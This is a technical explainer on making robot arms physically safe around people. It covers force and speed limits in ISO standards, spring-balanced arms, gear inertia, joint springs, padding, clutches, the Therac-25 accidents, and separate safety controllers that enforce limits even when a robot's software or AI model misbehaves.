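Vermeulen and Wisse had chosen the same 50 newtons fifteen years earlier, by a different calculation. They limited pressure to 10 newtons per square centimetre, below the lowest pain threshold they found in the literature, and assumed that a soft, rounded cover would spread the contact over at least 5 square centimetres. If the contact covered only half a square centimetre, the same force would produce ten times the pressure they considered safe.

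The mass and speed criteria together limit the energy of a blow. If all 10 kilograms moved at 0.25 metres per second, the arm would have 0.31 joules of kinetic energy, the same as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen about 3 centimetres. The payload, the gripper and the spinning rotors inside the motors can add to this.

Even 0.31 joules can produce a force above a contact limit when a body part cannot move away. Suppose a Class I arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms hits a hand lying on a table, and its motor force rises from zero at full speed to 50 newtons at standstill. With the hand stiffness from ISO/TS 15066, the contact force peaks at about 165 newtons and then settles at 50. The peak exceeds the 140-newton limit for sustained contact with the hand but stays below the 280-newton limit for brief contact.

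Besides the lower performance level for its safety functions, a Class I robot may need less safety equipment. Shida (2026), in *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*, gives the enabling switch as an example. This is a grip switch that stops the robot when the operator lets go or squeezes too hard. Portable control panels for Class II robots must have one, but whether those for Class I robots need one depends on a risk assessment. Shida, whose employer sells these switches, adds that Class I robots may do certain tasks alongside people without any safety features. Ferraro and colleagues point out that whoever installs the robot still has to assess the risks of the whole application.

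### Older robot limits and drone rules

The 2006 edition of ISO 10218-1, since withdrawn, had an earlier and much looser definition of a weak robot than Class I. It is usually quoted as accepting either a maximum power of 80 watts or a maximum static force of 150 newtons (ISO, 2006). The 6-volt arm, which is almost exactly at the Class I force and speed thresholds, delivers at most about 3 watts at the tip.

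The older limits also leave gaps if a robot has to meet only one of them. An arm that delivers 80 watts at 0.25 metres per second is pushing with 320 newtons, more than twice the sustained limit for a hand. An arm limited to 150 newtons could still reach a dangerous speed over a long swing. The 2011 edition gave no fixed method for limiting power and force. According to Universal Robots, which makes light industrial arms, manufacturers could use the robot's design, its safety functions or both.

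Drone regulators face a similar problem, since a drone may hit a bystander after its software or radio link has failed. The European Union's lightest class, C0, covers drones under 250 grams that fly no faster than 19 metres per second. The next class, C1, has the same speed limit and covers drones that weigh less than 900 grams or would transfer less than 80 joules to a person's head on impact at terminal velocity. In the United States, two of the Federal Aviation Administration's categories for flights over people require that any injury a drone could cause be less severe than that from a rigid object transferring about 15 joules in one category and 34 joules in the other.

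These energies are far higher than a Class I robot's. A 250-gram drone at 19 metres per second carries 45 joules, almost 150 times as much. The difference makes sense because drone rules mainly aim to prevent serious injury in a rare accident, whereas a robot in a shared workspace may touch the same person every day. A mass limit is also easier to verify than a speed limit, because anyone can weigh a drone on a kitchen scale, but its top speed may depend on its firmware.

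### Springs that carry the weight

Most of the torque in a slow arm goes into holding the arm up. Whitney and Hodgins found that a uniform 60-centimetre arm swinging through half a turn, with a peak speed of one revolution per second, needs 1.9 times as much torque to counter gravity as to accelerate. The ratio is higher at lower speeds. *Forbal* (2025), which describes a different kind of balanced arm, likewise attributes most of the joint torque at low to medium speeds to gravity and the forces of the arm's motion.

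A robot arm can do the same work with much weaker motors if something else carries its weight. A counterweight can do this, but a compact one is heavy. Whitney and Hodgins calculate that a counterweight mounted behind the shoulder at a fifth of the arm's length must weigh five times as much as the mass it balances. Springs are lighter. TU Delft's *Statically balanced arms* compares the Delft prototype to a desk lamp, whose springs hold the head wherever someone leaves it.

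For perfect balance, the energy that the mass loses as the arm sinks must equal the energy that the spring gains. Consider a mass m at distance l from the joint, and a spring of stiffness k_s that connects a point on the arm at distance r from the joint to a fixed point at distance a directly above it. If the spring's force is proportional to its whole length, the total energy at an angle θ from vertical is:

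```
E = m g l cos θ + ½ k_s (a² + r²) − k_s a r cos θ
```

When m g l = k_s a r, the terms that depend on the angle cancel, so the arm stays at any angle without help from a motor. Ordinary springs do not behave quite this way, so Vermeulen and Wisse used cables and pulleys to imitate a spring that does.

With the weight balanced, two 4.5-watt motors were enough to drive the shoulder, and 2.5-watt motors turned the other two joints. The prototype could carry 1.2 kilograms. In tests with a 2-kilogram mass in place of the hand and payload, two of three typical 0.8-metre movements took about 1.3 and 1.5 seconds. The third took 2.1 seconds, against a target of 1.5.

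Vermeulen and Wisse then measured the torques. The shoulder motors produced 7.8 and 7.9 newton-metres, slightly less than calculated, but the elbow motor produced 2.7, 15% more than calculated. Data-sheet figures are evidently too uncertain to serve as a guarantee. With every joint pushing at once, the arm's force did not exceed 50 newtons except within 22 centimetres of the shoulder and 10 centimetres of the elbow. The design calls for large protective spheres around those joints to keep people away from the stronger parts.

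In collision tests, Vermeulen and Wisse swung the arm at up to 0.94 metres per second into a 3.5-kilogram substitute for a human head. A centimetre of heavily damping foam covered the point of contact. The highest force in 22 collisions was 116 newtons, just under their limit of 125 but almost twice the 65 newtons that ISO later allowed for the face. Softer foams had compressed completely and caused much harder blows.

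These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title, because only one shoulder joint was moving in the collision tests and the substitute head was free to recoil. If the joints together reached the design speed of 1.65 metres per second, the force would rise in proportion, to about 200 newtons.

The fifth motor, which adjusts the springs for different payloads, is a further weakness, because a balanced arm keeps its low force limit only if software cannot unbalance it. Vermeulen and Wisse left this motor out of their safety calculations and did not run it during the experiments. If software set the springs for a full payload while the hand was empty, they would add about 9 newton-metres of upward torque at the shoulder when the arm was stretched out, more than either shoulder motor produces.

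The prototype moves almost four times too fast to qualify for Class I, but someone might reasonably prefer it to a slower, heavier arm that does qualify. Thresholds for mass, speed and force are easy to check, but they exclude some designs that reduce one hazard by more than they increase another.

### The work a weak arm can still do

A force of 50 newtons can hold up about 5 kilograms if springs carry the arm's own weight, but moving that load is harder. The 6-volt arm delivers its greatest power when it lifts 2.5 kilograms, including its own weight, at 12.5 centimetres per second. At that speed, raising a full saucepan by a metre would take eight seconds, and doing this all day might overheat the small motor.

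A weak arm can still do many household jobs, such as putting away cups, picking up toys, folding clothes, wiping a table lightly and pressing buttons. A full 1.5-litre bottle weighs about 15 newtons, and a weak arm cannot carry a crate of them or help someone out of a chair. The robotics laboratory at Université Laval, which also builds balanced arms, expects a robot that assists people to move loads of several kilograms. The laboratory notes on its page about reducing power that a heavy load limits how far a designer can cut inertia, and balancing the load's weight does not reduce its momentum.

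A 50-newton arm can open some doors but probably not all. Accessibility rules in the United States limit the force for opening most interior doors to about 22 newtons, which the arm can easily exert. Fire doors are exempt, and the International Building Code allows up to 133 newtons to set a heavier swinging door in motion. Breaking a refrigerator's magnetic seal may briefly take several tens of newtons, so the arm probably could not open some refrigerators.

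The force needed to pull a drawer open depends on its runners. A 10-kilogram wooden drawer that slides on wood with a friction coefficient of 0.3 takes about 29 newtons, and a 20-kilogram one takes about 59. On good rollers, either would need only a few newtons.

These comparisons assume that the full 50 newtons is available at the gripper. Vermeulen and Wisse applied their limit to the whole arm, and contact close to a joint produces the greatest force. The tip of their prototype can push sideways with at most about 21 newtons, calculated by their method of adding up the joints. The prototype can carry a bottle because its springs support the weight, but it might not be able to open an ordinary interior door.

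A mobile base can partly make up for weak arm motors. With the arm stretched straight towards the handle, the wheels can pull the door through the arm's structure, with very little effort from its motors. The wheels, rather than the arm's motors, then determine the force on anyone caught between the robot and the door.

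## Light arms, springs, clutches and padding

Even a weak motor can make an arm hit hard, because gears make its spinning rotor act like a much heavier one. Designers can reduce this effect with lower gear ratios or springs between the motor and the link. They can also pad the arm or fit joints that give way. Some of these remedies create new hazards when the software is hostile.

### How gears make a rotor feel heavy

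The rotor is the part of a motor that spins. One that weighs 20 grams and has a radius of 1 centimetre has a moment of inertia, or resistance to changes in its spin, of about 10⁻⁶ kg·m². Behind 360-to-1 gears, it turns 360 times for each turn of the joint, so it carries 360², or 129,600, times as much energy as it would if it turned with the joint. Anyone who stops the arm has to absorb that energy too. Engineers call the result *reflected inertia*. With N for the gear ratio, J for the rotor's moment of inertia and r for the distance from the joint to the point of contact:

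```
reflected inertia = N² J
effective mass    = N² J / r²
```

At 0.3 metres from the joint, the rotor adds about 1.4 kilograms to the arm's effective mass. Behind 100-to-1 gears, the same rotor adds only 0.11 kilograms. The table gives the peak force on a clamped hand from the rotor alone, assuming that the 12-volt motor from the previous section has this rotor. It leaves out friction, the motor's push and the mass of the arm.

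| Gear ratio | Effective mass of the rotor at 0.3 m (kg) | Force at a tip speed of 0.25 m/s (N) | Force at the motor's top speed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 0.11 | 23 | 164 |
| 360:1 | 1.4 | 82 | 164 |
| 720:1 | 5.8 | 164 | 164 |

At the same tip speed, an arm with a higher gear ratio hits harder. At the motor's top speed, the ratio doesn't affect the impact force, because a higher ratio slows the arm by the same factor that the rotor's greater apparent weight increases the force. The rotor then always carries 0.18 joules, which alone is enough to exceed the 140-newton limit for a clamped hand. Halving the motor's voltage also halves the impact force.

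The weighing test for Class I robots does not reveal any of this, because on a scale the rotor is still 20 grams.

### Lower gear ratios and motors at the base

An arm with a low gear ratio needs more motor torque to exert the same force. Suppose ten of the 12-volt motors drive one joint through 10-to-1 gears. Together they produce the same stall force as one motor with 100-to-1 gears, but their rotors' combined effective mass is only 0.011 kilograms, a tenth of the single rotor's. A designer would probably use one large motor, but the trade-off is similar.

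The low-ratio arm's drawbacks are weight, heat and speed. Ten stalled motors produce ten times as much heat as one. The arm's unloaded top speed rises from 1.8 to 18 metres per second, although it might run out of room before reaching that speed. The arm is gentler under careful software because so little mass is behind each movement, but it may be more dangerous under hostile software because the gears no longer keep it slow.

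Another way to lighten an arm is to put the motors in the base and connect them to the joints with cables, often called tendons, so the links don't have to carry the motors. But cables stretch and wear, and moving a motor to the base doesn't reduce its rotor's reflected inertia if the overall gear ratio stays the same.

Software can also make an arm feel lighter. Zanella and colleagues describe how an arm with more joints than its task requires can take a posture with a low effective mass in the direction of a likely collision. This is not an inherent limit, because an owner's program could just as easily choose the posture with the highest effective mass.

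### Crash tests on free heads

Making an arm lighter protects a person less than one might expect when the person can recoil. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) reported crash tests of robots that differed in weight by a factor of more than 150. The lightest was the Lightweight Robot III, a 14-kilogram arm developed by DLR, the German Aerospace Center, where the researchers worked.

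At a crash-test centre of the German automobile club ADAC, this arm struck a standard car-crash dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Its effective mass in the head tests was about 4 kilograms. The team then tested three industrial robots made by KUKA, which weighed 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, against a simpler replica of the dummy's head.

One of their measures was the Head Injury Criterion, which car makers use to estimate the risk of severe head injury. It raises the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the duration in seconds, using whichever part of the blow gives the highest score. Scores of 1,000 or more usually indicate a risk of very severe injury.

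The light arm's head, neck and chest results were all in the lowest quarter of the range that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme, rates as good. The 235-kilogram and 2,350-kilogram robots had nearly the same scores. Even at 3.7 metres per second, the heaviest robot scored 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of serious injury.

Once a robot is much heavier than the head it hits, extra mass barely changes the force, because the head moves away. Haddadin and colleagues calculate that an effective mass of 17 kilograms already produces 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy robot would. They compare being hit by such a robot to running into a wall at the same speed. By the same formula, a 4-kilogram arm produces about 70% of the maximum force and a 1-kilogram arm about 45%, so cutting mass reduces the force mainly in arms that are already light.

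The team also hit a volunteer with the light arm, at up to 2.7 metres per second on the chest, abdomen and shoulder and up to 1.5 on the head, without causing injury. For a 4-kilogram arm hitting the face at 1.5 metres per second when the head is free to move, the formula behind the ISO limits gives about 600 newtons, nine times the face limit. This result suggests a wide margin between the limits and injury, but a test on one volunteer cannot establish how wide it is for other people or other parts of the head.

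A low Head Injury Criterion score doesn't rule out broken bones. The forces in the DLR tests reached thousands of newtons, enough to break some facial bones. Using cautious values for bone stiffness, Haddadin and colleagues estimate that a heavy robot could break most of the facial bones they examined at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and that the forehead could withstand about 2 metres per second. They think these estimates may overstate the danger by about a factor of two. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) note that no service robot of the time came near the criterion's danger threshold, so the criterion was a poor guide to minor injuries. They consider bone-fracture forces and chest compression better measures.

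Haddadin and colleagues considered the limits in the 2006 edition of ISO 10218, including the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second, unnecessarily restrictive. Their view is reasonable if the aim is to prevent serious injury to people who can recoil, but much weaker if the aim is to prevent pain or if the person might be trapped.

The replica head left some doubt about the industrial-robot results. In a follow-up, *The “DLR Crash Report”*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2009) set out to verify the earlier findings with ADAC's standard equipment.

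### Clamped heads

When the head cannot move, the robot's mass matters a great deal. Haddadin and colleagues simulated these impacts using measurements from the robots, rather than clamping a dummy. The table gives the peak forces at 2 metres per second.

| Robot | Weight (kg) | Effective mass (kg) | Force on clamped upper jaw (kN) | Force on clamped forehead (kN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight Robot III | 14 | 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
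| KUKA KR3 | 54 | 12 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 | 67 | 5.1 | 16.3 |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 | 1,870 | 23.6 | 86.3 |

The upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kilonewtons, so all four robots would break it. All but the lightest would also break the forehead. If a person's chest were clamped, the heaviest robots could cause fatal injuries.

The formula for clamped contact, F = v√(m_R k), gives almost the same jaw forces as the simulation for the three lighter robots if the jaw's stiffness is 100 newtons per millimetre. For the heaviest robot it gives 27 kilonewtons instead of 23.6, probably because the simulated robots braked as hard as they could after contact. An owner could program a robot to keep pushing instead, so the forces could exceed those in the table.

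At 1 metre per second, the light arm pressed on the jaw with 0.6 kilonewtons in the simulation. Haddadin and colleagues treat this speed as safe for that arm, but the safety margin is only about a tenth. They warn that bone strength varies widely between people and that the data do not apply to children or the elderly.

### Springs between the motor and the link

In a *series elastic actuator*, a spring connects the gears to the link. When the link hits a person and stops, the rotor can keep turning for a moment and compress the spring. The person first feels only the link's mass, and the rotor's energy arrives later and more gently.

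If the link of the 6-volt arm from the previous section, with its 360-to-1 gears, has an effective mass of 0.5 kilograms and the rotor adds 1.4 kilograms, the arm hits a clamped hand at 0.25 metres per second with about 95 newtons. A joint spring with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre at the tip reduces the first peak to about 48 newtons. That peak comes after 4 milliseconds, by which time the rotor has moved only 1 millimetre further and the spring adds 2 newtons.

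An early series elastic actuator for the arms of Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, had a 25-watt motor, 66-to-1 gears and a steel spring that twisted. The spring's stiffness was 34 newton-metres per radian. At 0.3 metres from the joint, that equals about 0.4 newtons per millimetre, compared with 75 for a human hand. Sensors on the spring measured its twist, and therefore the force on the joint. NASA's humanoid Valkyrie also uses series elastic actuators.

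The drawback is slower control. To change the force on the link, the motor first has to wind or unwind the spring, and a soft spring makes a fast arm wobble around its target.

One remedy is to use two motors for each joint. A large motor supplies the slow, strong forces through a spring, and a small motor connected directly to the joint makes the quick corrections, which restores some of the lost speed. The large motor can sit near the base, where its weight adds little to the moving arm. In a collision, the person first feels the inertia of the link and the small rotor. The arm needs more motors, however, and is more complicated to build. A robot at Stanford used compressed air for the strong forces and small electric motors for the fast ones.

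Another remedy is a joint that is stiff while the arm starts and stops, when accuracy matters, and becomes soft at high speed, when a collision would do the most harm. *Optimization and Fail Safety of Antagonistic Actuation for pHRI* (pHRI stands for physical human-robot interaction) acknowledges that an earlier analysis in favour of this idea assumed direct control of stiffness, which no real mechanism can provide. The paper instead uses two motors that pull against each other through springs, much as the biceps and triceps do.

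The springs in such a joint have to stiffen as they stretch, because with ordinary springs, pulling harder on both sides would not change the joint's stiffness. The choice of spring also determines how much the stiffness can vary. In one design with air-filled artificial muscles, raising the pressure from 0.5 to 4.5 bar makes the joint nine times as stiff. In a comparable design with cone-shaped metal springs, the stiffness varies only by a factor of 1.5.

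A hostile program could keep a variable-stiffness joint stiff while the arm moves fast. The soft setting is therefore a configured limit, and a cautious estimate of the first impact should assume the stiffest setting the mechanism allows.

### When springs do not soften the first blow

A joint spring can only remove the rotor's contribution to an impact. If the effective mass is 0.1 kilograms for the link and 1.2 kilograms for the rotor, a very soft spring reduces the first force peak on a clamped body part by 72%. If the effective mass is 3 kilograms for the link and 1 kilogram for the rotor, the reduction is only 13%.

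The spring must also be much softer than whatever the arm hits, or it will transmit the rotor's push before the impact force peaks. A blow to a hard skull ends so quickly that even a fairly stiff joint can isolate the rotor, but a blow to a soft part of the body lasts longer and requires a softer spring.

Haddadin and colleagues found that softer joints would not reduce the force of a head impact from their light arm. At 2 metres per second, the peak in contact force lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds and was practically over before the joint torque began to rise. The arm's gears and torque sensors already flexed enough to keep the rotor's inertia from adding to the impact. Simulations with three joint stiffnesses gave practically the same contact force and an identical Head Injury Criterion score of 28.8. The team thought softer joints might still help in collisions with softer body parts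 such as the arm, and did not extend the finding to stiff, heavy industrial robots.

The same tests showed that collision-detection software cannot soften such a blow either. The team switched the arm to a yielding mode within a millisecond of contact, but the injury scores did not change because the motors could not remove the arm's energy fast enough. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2008) had already reported that even instant detection would not help in very rigid head impacts with links of similar inertia.

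Joint springs can still protect the robot. In impacts at 1 metre per second or more, the torque in the light arm's joints exceeded their rated maximum for several milliseconds. A softer joint would have reduced this torque without changing the impact on the head.

Part of the early enthusiasm for springs came from a unit error. Haddadin and colleagues point out that two influential papers from 2004 calculated the Head Injury Criterion with acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the criterion raises acceleration to the power 2.5, this inflated the scores about 300-fold. The rigid arms in those papers therefore posed far less risk of severe head injury than the scores suggested.

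### Springs that speed up the arm

The main objection to joint springs is that they store energy. Suppose the 6-volt arm's gripper catches on the edge of a table and the motor pushes with increasing force, up to its maximum of 50 newtons. The spring compresses by 25 millimetres and stores 0.63 joules. If the gripper then slips free, the 0.5-kilogram link can reach about 1.6 metres per second, more than six times the motor's top speed. At that speed it would hit a clamped hand with about 300 newtons.

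A program can also make a link driven through a spring move faster than its motor. If the motor starts abruptly, the link first lags behind and then swings forward at up to twice the motor's speed. If the motor first runs backwards and reverses at the right moment, the link can in theory reach four times the motor's speed. Real motors fall short of this because they slow down under load and take time to reverse, and friction removes some of the energy.

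Haddadin and colleagues confirm that a suitable movement can drive a link faster than its motor, but they give no figure for the gain. They conclude that a springy joint may be more dangerous than a stiff one in the worst case, and call for extra measures in control and planning. Those measures stop working if the owner replaces the software that contains them.

Designers can reduce the gain mechanically. A stiffer spring stores less energy at the same force, but it isolates the rotor less well. A solid stop can limit the spring's travel. In the 6-volt arm, 7 millimetres of travel is just enough to absorb the rotor's own energy, and a stop at that point reduces the release speed from 1.6 to about 0.44 metres per second.

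A damper resists fast movement, like a door closer, and turns some of the stored energy into heat. A damper just strong enough to stop the link swinging past its resting point would reduce the release speed to about 0.6 metres per second. In a collision, it would immediately transmit up to 16 newtons of the rotor's force. If the damping comes from the motor controller instead of a physical part, an owner's program can switch it off.

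### Soft covers

Padding works at the point of contact, so it softens the impact of both the link and the rotor. Haddadin and colleagues recommend it for the hard, fast impacts in which neither softer joints nor collision detection helped.

The padding and the flesh act like two springs in a row, and the softer one largely determines the force. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms that hits a free face at 1 metre per second produces almost 400 newtons. A cover that behaves like a simple spring must compress by about 31 millimetres to reduce the force to the face limit of 65 newtons. Foam cannot compress to nothing, so the cover might have to be 5 centimetres thick. At half the speed, 7 millimetres of compression is enough.

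If the foam is too thin or too soft, it compresses completely and the hard arm behind it delivers the rest of the blow, as happened in some of the Delft tests described earlier. Padding is also difficult to fit on a gripper that has to hold small objects.

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviews 121 studies and lists springy and yielding mechanisms among recent trends in humanoid safety. The label "soft" gives little information about how hard an arm hits. A useful test would measure the peak force at a stated speed, with the arm's heaviest part in its least favourable posture.

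### Sustained pressing

Neither a joint spring nor a soft cover limits how hard an arm can keep pressing. In the clamped-hand example, the first peak is 48 newtons with a spring, but the motor then winds up the spring until the arm presses with its full 50 newtons. A stronger motor would make the final force higher. Haddadin and colleagues likewise point out that during clamping, a robot without collision detection increases its motor torque to follow its planned path, however soft its joints. Padding can still reduce the pressure by spreading the force over a larger area.

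Even a light arm can break a clamped person's bones when it is nearly straight. DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) describes a demonstration in which the Lightweight Robot III presses on a clamped head while its elbow moves from one side to the other. According to Haddadin and colleagues, a rigid arm with the same motor torques could break a clamped upper jaw if contact began within the last 27 centimetres before the arm was fully stretched. Collision detection that reacted at a tenth of the maximum torque reduced this zone to about 2 centimetres. Detection works here because the force builds up slowly, but if it runs in software that the owner can replace, the full 27 centimetres can become dangerous again.

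### Clutches and breakaway joints

A slip clutch limits how hard a robot arm can keep pressing. In its simplest form, a spring squeezes two plates together, and friction between them carries torque from the gears to the link. Above a certain torque, the plates slip, however hard the motor turns. This limit is inherent if the spring has a fixed setting, but configured if the squeeze comes from an electromagnet under software control.

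The 12-volt arm with 720-to-1 gears can press with 202 newtons at its tip. A clutch that slips at 15 newton-metres reduces this to 50 newtons. It also limits the force that the rotor adds to an impact. If the link's effective mass is 0.5 kilograms and the arm hits a clamped hand at 0.25 metres per second, the clutch reduces the peak force from about 170 newtons to at most 120. It can't reduce the force that comes from the link itself.

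Because the clutch limits torque, it allows more force closer to the joint, and the arm can still press with 150 newtons at 10 centimetres. The clutch also doesn't remove the extra force that comes from gravity or a nearly straight elbow. Unless springs or counterweights balance the arm, the clutch's slipping torque must be high enough to hold up the arm and its load. Wear, heat and stray grease can change that torque.

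A breakaway joint near the tool avoids the problem of the nearly straight arm, because it responds to the force at the tool whatever the arm's posture. The 54-kilogram KUKA robot in the DLR tests had such a joint. When the joint gave way, only the 1.4 kilograms of the joint and test head took part in the impact, instead of an effective mass of 12 kilograms. The robot's Head Injury Criterion scores were lower than those of the 14-kilogram arm. By the clamped formula, this reduction in mass would cut the force by about two thirds if the joint gave way immediately.

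This protection covers only contact with the tool and would not help someone hit by the robot's forearm or elbow. A breakaway joint can also move only a limited distance before the arm behind it starts to push again, so something has to stop the arm before then. On the KUKA robot, the joint also triggered an emergency stop.

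## Safety controllers that run apart from the robot's main computer

Many robot arms are too strong or too fast for their hardware alone to protect people, so they depend on a safety controller that stops the arm when it exceeds a stored limit. Such a limit is easier to change than a motor, but the robot's AI model and motion controller can't simply bypass it. The best-documented case of what can happen without a separate safety layer comes from medicine.

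### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times stronger, which passed through a target and a filter on a turntable. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient directly.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that checked the beam and mechanical interlocks, which keep a machine from running when a part is out of place. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, chose not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

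Two of the accidents happened at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. Each time, the operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons so quickly that a programming error left the machine in a dangerous state. Doctors had prescribed 180 rads for the first patient, and later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 in less than a second. The display showed too low a dose because the radiation had overloaded the sensors. Both patients died from the overdoses.

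The Therac-20's software contained the same error that killed patients on the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, when a new class started. Frank Borger, a physicist there, traced the problem to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The machine's independent circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

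The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that software alone could not ensure safe operation. Leveson and Turner report that it demanded a hardware interlock for the turntable. The manufacturer also added a circuit to stop the beam after a single dangerous pulse. The company's 1983 safety analysis had put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but it left out programming errors.

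Robot safety controllers usually run software too. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Because a safety controller has a narrow job, its program can be short enough to test thoroughly. A fault in the robot's AI model does not affect the controller as long as the two share no processor, sensor or power circuit that the fault could disable.

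### An overspeed event, step by step

Suppose a newly installed model commands the invented half-metre arm from the first section to swing as fast as it can. The arm hits like a 4-kilogram object, and its motor can push with 60 newtons at the tip. Its safety controller has a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second at the tip, or 1 radian per second at the shoulder.

Two encoders, sensors that measure angles, track the shoulder's movement. One is on the motor shaft and the other is on the joint, beyond the gears. Each sends its readings to a different processor in the safety controller, bypassing the main computer. One processor calculates the joint's speed by dividing the motor's speed by the gear ratio, while the other calculates it directly from the joint encoder's readings. The processors then compare their results. If these differ by more than a small tolerance, the controller stops the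 arm, even if neither speed is too high, because an encoder may have failed or a gear may have slipped.

In this case the two results agree, and both exceed the limit. Either processor can trigger safe torque off, even if the other fails. The safety controller then cuts the current to the brakes. Robot brakes typically use springs to grip and an electromagnet to hold them open, so they close when the current stops.

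The timeline in the table is invented but plausible. It assumes that the motor keeps accelerating the arm until the power is cut, that the brakes take 50 milliseconds to close, and that they then resist with the same 60 newtons at the tip.

| Time after the arm passes the limit | Event | Tip speed (m/s) | Distance travelled (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Speed passes the limit | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 ms | Safe torque off | 0.65 | 6 |
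| 60 ms | Brakes grip | 0.65 | 38 |
| 103 ms | Arm stops | 0 | 52 |

The arm exceeds its limit by 30% and carries 69% more energy than it would at the limit. If it is swinging downwards, gravity could add up to roughly another 0.5 metres per second before the brakes grip, minus any speed lost to friction in the gears. An installer who needs the arm to stay below 0.5 metres per second therefore has to set the limit below that speed.

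### Stop functions in the motor drive

The standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines safety functions for motor drives, the most basic of which is safe torque off (STO). A drive turns a brushless motor by switching transistors on and off in a sequence that makes the magnetic field rotate. STO blocks the signals that switch the transistors, often through two independent circuits. The drive may remain connected to its power supply, but it can no longer keep the motor turning.

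Even if two transistors fail and let current through, a permanent-magnet motor can only jerk to the nearest position where its magnets line up with the field. In a motor with five pairs of magnetic poles and 100-to-1 gears, that jerk moves the tip of a half-metre arm at most about 3 millimetres.

Safe stop 1 (SS1) first slows the motor under power and then applies STO. This usually stops an arm sooner than letting it coast until the brakes close, and it reduces brake wear. But the slowing may depend on ordinary software. In one version of SS1, the drive cuts the power after a set time, whether or not the motor has slowed. If that time is 300 milliseconds and a hostile program accelerates the arm at 5 metres per second squared instead of braking, an arm moving at 1 metre per second reaches 2.5 metres per second unless another limit stops it first. Another version monitors the deceleration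 and cuts the power as soon as the motor fails to slow as planned, so it is a better choice when the motion controller cannot be trusted.

Safely limited speed (SLS) keeps a running motor from exceeding a set speed, and safely limited torque (SLT) does the same for torque. If the motor exceeds either limit, the drive stops it with a function such as safe torque off (STO) or safe stop 1 (SS1). A robot arm that may touch people needs both limits.

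### The safety functions of one current arm

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, part of the manual for the UR20 arm, lists more than 20 safety functions. The table below gives those most relevant to contact with a person. Users can adjust all of them except the limit on joint torque, which the manufacturer sets at the factory.

| Safety function | What it limits | Stated tolerance |
|---|---|---|
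| Joint speed | How fast each joint turns | 1.15° per second |
| Tool and elbow speed | How fast the tool centre point and the elbow move | 50 mm/s |
| Force | How hard the tool and the elbow can push | 25 N |
| Momentum | The whole arm's momentum | 3 kg·m/s |
| Power | The sum of each joint's torque times its speed | 10 W |
| Stopping time | How long the arm takes to stop | 50 ms |
| Stopping distance | How far the arm travels while stopping | 40 mm |
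| Joint torque | The torque at each joint | None given |

The tolerances are large enough that an arm with a 250-millimetre-per-second limit can move 50 millimetres per second faster, which gives it 44% more kinetic energy. To stay within the 140-newton limit for a clamped hand, a cautious installer would set the force limit to 115 newtons. The momentum limit is too coarse to protect a face. An arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms must stay below 0.16 metres per second to meet the face limit. At that speed its momentum is 0.64 kg·m/s, about a fifth of the momentum limit's tolerance.

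The force function limits the strong outward push of a nearly straight arm, which a simple clutch cannot do. The UR20 continuously recalculates how much torque each joint may produce in the arm's current posture without exceeding the force limit at the tool or elbow. To keep the outward push to 50 newtons in the Delft prototype, such a function would have to reduce the elbow's maximum torque from 2.7 newton-metres to about 1.8 when the elbow is 10 degrees short of straight, and to 0.9 at 5 degrees. The UR20's function covers only the tool and the elbow, so a hand caught closer to a joint could experience a higher force. A separate function limits clamping at the wrist, but users can disable it.

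Monitoring the speed of only two points, the elbow and the tool, is enough to cover the part of the arm between them, because no point on a rigid segment can move faster than the faster of its two ends.

When the arm exceeds a limit or the controller detects an internal fault, the controller stops the arm and cuts power to the drives, either immediately (stop category 0) or after a controlled stop (category 1). Other events, such as a signal from a light curtain, trigger a category 2 stop, in which the arm halts but the drives stay powered.

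### Failure rates and performance levels

Each performance level (PL) in ISO 13849-1 corresponds to a range of rates at which a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that a fault leaves the limit unenforced. PL b allows between 3 and 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and PL d allows between 0.1 and 1.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required PL d with a category 3 structure. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, which in practice usually requires two channels like those in the overspeed example. Ferraro and colleagues explain that, for Class II robots, the 2025 edition also allows PL d with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour as an alternative. This makes a category 2 structure possible, where a single channel performs the safety function and other circuitry tests it at intervals. If the channel fails between tests, the limit is not enforced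 until the next test.

Class I robots need only PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. The table converts the rates into years and failures, assuming the robots run day and night.

| Safety function | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time to failure, one robot | Failures per year, 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest acceptable PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 88 |
| Second route for Class II | 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 258 years | 3.9 |
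| UR20, highest rate stated | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 634 years | 1.6 |

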